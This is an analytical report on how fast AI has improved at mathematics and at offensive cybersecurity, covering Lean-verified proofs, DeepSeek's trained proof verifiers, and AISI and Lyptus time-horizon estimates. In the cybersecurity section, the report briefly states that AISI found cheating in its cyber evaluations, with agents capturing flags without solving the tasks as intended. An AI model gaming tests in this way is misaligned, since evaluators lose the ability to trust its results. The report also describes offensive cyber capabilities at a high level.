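The same model scored 98% on one benchmark and 3% on another, although Lean is at least as reliable a verifier as an answer key, so a problem can be easy to check and still hard to solve. Specialists had failed for decades to solve many of the Erdős problems, and some may have no proof either way. Solving them also takes more than mathematical insight, because the model has to write its proof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, an earlier Erdős problem that an OpenAI model resolved in an 18-page written proof. The Lean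 version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relied on a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain.

One run in which four of the five models scored zero is not enough to calculate a growth rate. But other solutions came quickly. Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before August 2026. By 29 October, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That count includes solutions from OpenAI's early October release of more than 700 AI-written proofs. It has no budget limit and no record of failed attempts, so it is not comparable with Astra's 3%.

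Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that evidence of this kind had mostly "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Companies announce successes but not failures, and rarely disclose what they spent or how much their mathematicians guided the model.

The largest claims came after OpenAI's October release. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that he published 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper, and that independent mathematicians had run the code through several proof checkers by the next day. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof. In early December it had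 not decided who, if anyone, should receive the prize, according to headlines collected on AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*.

### What a program cannot check

A Lean proof is useful only if its formal statement matches the original question, and people still have to check that. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics, is free of contradictions. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five physicists accepted it after checking that the formal version stated the right problem. The written proof was 1,147 pages long, and the committee members said "we do not claim to fully understand" it. They could accept it without following the whole argument because Lean had checked the steps.

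The formal and written versions of a proof can also differ. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, and OpenAI said that its models might have produced two different proofs. If the proofs do differ, the Lean check does not verify the one in the paper.

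Experts cannot easily close that gap. The LessWrong post *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* cites Alexander Gerko's view that there are already too few mathematicians to process the results people are getting from AI. With Lean, experts no longer need to decide whether a theorem is true, but they still need to explain why it is true and whether it matters.

### Training models to write proofs

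A model can practise contest problems against an answer key, but an answer key doesn't help with a question like "prove that there are infinitely many primes", which already states the result, so a grader has to read the argument. Even so, models became good at such proofs early. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that gives most of its credit for written proofs, experimental models solved every problem except the last and hardest, as Epoch AI noted.

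OpenAI's researchers credited general-purpose RL and more computing power while the model worked, rather than a method built for olympiads. Google said it had trained its model on theorem-proving data and given it a collection of good solutions. Neither company published its method in detail.

In November 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model trained to write mathematical proofs. DeepSeek needed a verifier for written proofs that was practical to use in training, so it trained one. Experts scored AI-written proofs as complete, mostly sound or fatally flawed, and the verifier learned to predict their scores and list the errors it found. Because a verifier could predict the right score while listing errors that weren't there, another model checked whether the listed errors were real.

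DeepSeek then trained a proof-writing model, using the verifier's scores as the reward. It also rewarded the model for grading its own proofs accurately, so training favored finding and fixing mistakes before submitting a proof. As the proofs became harder to judge, DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on each difficult one and used the combined verdicts to train a better verifier. Using a lot of computing power on each problem, the finished model reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 olympiad and 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students.

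This resembles the AI grading of office work, where most of the projects that a lenient judge passed were bad, but it probably works better in mathematics because an error in a proof is specific. If a verifier objects that step 7 assumes what the proof is supposed to show, another model can check step 7 to see whether the objection is correct. An objection that a presentation won't suit its audience is much harder to settle. Developers can also have models write proofs in Lean, a program that checks every step, so a model can't get a flawed proof accepted by sounding persuasive. According to *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, an article on the Czech business site e15, the proofs that pass can serve as error-free training data for later models.

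Written proofs therefore went from hard to check to fairly easy to check within a short time, because developers paid for experts, graders and computing power. DeepSeek had to build a verifier before it could train the proof writer, which supports the view that checkability matters. Checkability is also partly a result of developers' focus, since a field they ignored would not have acquired such a verifier. Olympiad proofs are short, and experts agree on what counts as a gap in them, so DeepSeek's results do not show that an AI grader would be reliable on a proof of 1,147 pages.

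### How much effort developers put in

There are no public figures for the share of any developer's training that goes to mathematics, but indirect evidence suggests it is substantial. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI paid Epoch AI to produce 300 problems for FrontierMath and owns them. Barber and Denain's interviewees ranked maths and code as the most plentiful kinds of RL environment, though some thought the share of maths was shrinking.

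OpenAI had access to some of the test problems, so it could have trained on them. If it had, its models should have done better on the 28 Tier 4 problems it could see than on the 20 that Epoch AI kept back, but they did worse. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI could see and 50% of the others, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%. The samples are small, and Epoch AI did not find the GPT-5.4 Pro difference statistically significant. The results give no sign that OpenAI trained on the test problems, but they don't show how much it trained on similar ones.

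Developers also use mathematics to advertise their models. OpenAI put Astra's Tier 4 score near the top of its launch announcement and published two new results about prime numbers the same day. One shows that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 186 of each other, improving on the previous best bound of 240. e15 reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 cooperating agents for nearly four days on the Navier-Stokes problem, which suggests that the company does not regard mathematics as a sideline.

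The article also suggests a commercial motive. Companies that design chips or write software for aircraft and nuclear plants would pay a great deal for a guarantee that their products meet a specification, and theorem-proving tools could provide it. That revenue is mostly hoped for, but developers evidently had reasons other than current sales to train on mathematics.

### Which prediction held

AI progressed at least as fast in mathematics as in software on the two measures that give doubling times, and Tier 4 scores also rose quickly. The verification explanation predicted this, while the emphasis explanation predicted slower progress in a neglected field.

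Developers had not neglected mathematics, so this counts only against the narrow claim that coding revenue drives progress. A broader version of the emphasis explanation, in which developers pick a few fields for money, prestige or usefulness in research, fits just as well. Claude's rise from under 10% to 88% on Tier 4 in about seven months also fits the broader version, because Anthropic's earlier models were weak at mathematics even though the answers were just as easy to check.

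Written proofs could provide a better test, because the verification explanation predicts slower progress on them than on problems with an answer key. Models reached gold-medal standard on olympiad proofs in the same month that the best Tier 4 score was 6.3%, but Tier 4 problems are much harder, so the comparison is weak evidence. Nobody has published a proper test, which would give many generations of models the same problems twice, once asking for a proof and once for only a final answer.

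Training on code may also have contributed to progress in mathematics. A Lean proof is a program that either compiles or fails, and the models could run Python even on Tier 4. Training a model to fix code until its tests pass also trains much of the skill it needs to repair a broken Lean proof. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, mathematics and software are closer to a single case than to two independent ones.

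## Cybersecurity: gains in a field close to coding

Much security work is reading other people's code and writing small programs, so cybersecurity is even closer to software engineering than mathematics is. If skill spreads from coding to nearby fields, models should get better at security tasks even if no developer trains them for it. They have improved quickly. The British government estimates that time horizons grew almost as fast on security tasks as on software, while an independent estimate is that they grew half to two-thirds as fast. The growth rates alone do not show whether practice at coding caused the improvement.

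### A hidden string as the verifier

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests frontier models, often before their release. It estimates time horizons from its "narrow cyber suite" of self-contained tasks, which test particular skills such as finding a weakness in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the suite has 96 tasks and sorts 70 of them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security background, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten.

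The tasks are easy to score because they work like capture-the-flag competitions. Whoever builds the task hides a long string of random characters, the flag, where only someone who has solved the task should be able to read it. The verifier compares the agent's answer with the flag in a fraction of a second, and the flag is too long to guess. An agent can also check its own work, because finding the flag usually shows that it has succeeded. For longer exercises, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where an attack takes many steps, and counts the steps the agent completes.

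A flag proves only that the agent obtained the string, not that it solved the task as intended. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Defensive work is also harder to score than attacks. A program can check that a repair closes a known weakness, but no test can confirm that a network has no other weaknesses.

### Eight months, then 4.7, then above the trend

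AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. METR usually reports 50% horizons, and its two software estimates for the same model are 122 and 164 minutes. At METR's usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons, these imply an 80% horizon of 20 to 41 minutes, so the model's cyber and software horizons were not far apart.

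In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber horizons doubled every eight months, or grew 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it estimated that they had doubled every 4.7 months, or grown 5.9-fold a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024. Leaving out any single model kept that estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did far better than either trend implied. In May AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

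AISI could no longer settle the question with its test suite, because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. AISI had also timed few people on those six tasks, so the highest estimates depend mostly on guesses about how long the work takes.

### Timing ten professionals

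Sean Peters's independent study from mid-2025, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five security benchmarks and found that time horizons doubled about every five months. The best models had a 50% horizon of only six minutes, while o3's software horizon was about two hours.

Much of that gap probably came from the human times. For one benchmark, Peters used the time the first team to solve each problem took in a competition, and he based many of his other estimates on those times. Because those teams were fast, the tasks looked short. Peters agreed with a reader that this could explain a large part of the gap with METR's results. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) adds that he tested the models in a single shot. If the human times were all too short by a similar factor, the six-minute level would be wrong but the five-month doubling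 time would still hold.

Peters recounts in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that his research led to the founding of Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit. Lyptus repeated the study with ten professional security practitioners and 291 tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the 50% horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 to about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Both models were above Lyptus's trend lines, according to a passage quoted in *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026).

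| Estimate | Success rate | Models released | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, security | 50% | About five years to mid-2025 | About 5 months |
| Lyptus, security | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, security | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| AISI, security, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | Up to late 2025 | 8 months |
| AISI, security, February 2026 | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
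| METR, software | 50% | Since 2019 | 6.5 months |
| METR, software | 50% | Since 2024 | 2.9 months |
| METR's software data, refitted by AISI | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |

Lyptus's figures suggest that security horizons grew more slowly than software horizons over the same periods, while AISI's suggest almost no difference. Neither shows security horizons growing faster before the spring of 2026.

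### Larger budgets and harder tests

AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that this limit also lowers the measured growth rate. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long one, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

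When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens, the 80% horizon of the best models rose from roughly two hours to 14. No task in the suite that AISI described in May is that long, so the 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation. Older models gained less, which made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. A doubling time of 4.7 months at the lower limit would become 2.9 months at the higher one. Lyptus saw a similar effect when it raised GPT-5.3-Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million, which increased the model's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

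AISI thinks that extra computing power helps most where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, as in code, security and mathematics. On HealthBench, which tests answers about health, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. If this pattern is general, horizons will lengthen faster in fields where agents can check their work as models learn to use more computing power, even if developers have not favoured those fields. But AISI lists this as an open question, and a health answer may need less work than a security task.

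Later tests were harder. The Last Ones, a cyber range with 32 steps, would take an expert about 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI saw this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have since solved Zero Energy, a range that took five months to build, and that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in just over five hours.

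Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A solution was easy to check even though nobody had prepared one in advance, as with a proof of a new theorem in Lean. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no human defenders, so the result does not show that the models could break into a well-defended company.

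*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' security skills, compares the same two generations of OpenAI models. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, it rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any challenges in the top category. The log-odds of success rose by 0.9 to 2.3 in about three months. That is at least twice the software rate of 0.15 a month, but it comes from one pair of models.

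### Are the best software models also the best at security?

Models that lead in coding broadly lead in cybersecurity too. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex were among the leaders in both in February 2026. But a model that is better at everything would also lead in both, so it is more useful to compare models of similar general ability.

Epoch AI's Cyber ECI makes this comparison possible. Because the general index includes almost no security benchmarks, Epoch AI adds 34 of them and refits the whole index with an older statistical method. It then calculates each model's security score the same way it calculates scores for its software and mathematics indices, so the Cyber ECI can't show whether security skills are growing faster either.

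One way to test for spillover from coding to security is to subtract each model's general index from its software and security indices, then check whether the two differences rise and fall together. Suppose two hypothetical models both have a general index of 155. The first scores 160 on software and 159 on security, and the second scores 151 and 152. If most models followed this pattern, software and security skill would be correlated even after accounting for general ability. If the second model instead scored 159 on security, something other than software skill would have to explain that score. Small differences would mean little, because Epoch AI fits the general index it shows beside the Cyber ECI separately.

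METR's estimate of the software time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than twice its estimate for GPT-5.3-Codex, but Lyptus measured almost the same security horizon for both, 3.2 and 3.1 hours. METR's estimates for horizons that long can be off by a factor of two, so this is weak evidence against a close link between software and security ability.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show a different pattern, comparing better with Claude models on narrow tasks than on long attacks. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the range The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. Long attacks seem to require sustained work over many steps, which short tasks do not test. Anthropic's models were already unusually good at long computer tasks, and that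 strength may have carried over to security. But AISI can't tell whether the other models stalled because they lacked planning ability or security skill.

### What developers say about the source of the skill

Outsiders mostly have to rely on developers' accounts of what they trained their models on. Anthropic wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, "despite not being specifically designed to improve at offensive cyber capabilities", did better than the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku in simulated network attacks when neither had a special toolkit. Anthropic gave this as an example of what general scaling does.

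Anthropic was describing its own product, and a company may prefer to present a dangerous skill as a by-product. "Not specifically designed" also does not rule out security exercises in the ordinary coding data. The comparison is between a larger and a smaller model, so it is better evidence of general progress than of spillover from coding. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the statement cannot explain the jump in 2026. Anthropic added that researchers still needed to find out how much additional training on security tasks would help.

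Products built for coding have spread security skill more visibly. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a study in which people struggled with the harder capture-the-flag challenges, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. RAND says that people without security expertise can now solve all of those challenges with AI agents available to anyone who can install Claude Code. However, the models also improved as people moved from chatbots to agents, so RAND's comparison does not separate the effect of better models from the effect of agents.

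### Three readings of the same growth

Models may learn to read unfamiliar code, run tools and recover from errors while training on software, then use the same skills on security tasks. If so, developers' emphasis on coding would also drive growth in security. Suppose a field's horizon is proportional to the effort behind it, and a quarter of the effort spent on coding also counts towards security. The security horizon would always be a quarter as long as the software horizon, and both would double in the same time. Claude Opus 4.6's horizons of 3.2 hours on security and 12 hours on software happen to have about that ratio, although the two studies used different tasks and budgets.

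The growth could also come from security tasks being easy to verify. Checking a flag is as simple as running a test suite, so developers can have models practise on these tasks, and agents can tell when they have succeeded. If so, security would have improved quickly even if developers had never prioritised coding.

Alternatively, AISI's 4.7 months for security may be close to the 4.2 months for software partly because the two measurements test some of the same skills. METR's suite contains security tasks, and some of AISI's tasks are largely programming.

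All three readings and general progress predict similar doubling times for security and software. GPT-6 Astra improved in security and also achieved record scores in mathematics, as we would expect from general progress.

A developer could separate most of these causes by training copies of one model on different material, with the same computing power for each. One copy would practise code with no security tasks, another mathematics, another conversation and another security. If coding skill carries over to security, the coding copy should gain much more on AISI's suite than the mathematics and conversation copies. If any training makes a model better at everything, all three should gain about the same amount. If the security copy gained far more than the others, that would show that direct practice in a field with checkable results matters most. Researchers could run a smaller version of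 this experiment with open-weight models.

Overlap between cybersecurity and coding is easier to test. METR could drop the security tasks from its suite and refit the software trend, and AISI could sort its tasks by how much programming they need. If overlap explains the similar growth, models should have improved much less on security tasks that need little code.

Measuring progress on defensive work would help show whether AI's gains in cybersecurity come from developers' focus on coding or from how easily results can be checked, because defence is about as close to coding as attack is but harder to check. If the gains spill over from coding, models should improve equally fast at both, but if they depend on easy checking, progress on defence should be slower. RAND points out that tests of attack alone leave out whatever help AI gives defenders.

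In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was far above both of AISI's security trends, but adding it to METR's data shortened AISI's estimate of the software doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0. If security skill simply followed coding skill, the model's software time horizon should have jumped too. Anthropic may have trained the model more on security, or the model's coding skill may have passed a level at which many security tasks became possible. But METR's suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so Mythos Preview may have improved just as much on software without the gain appearing in METR's data.
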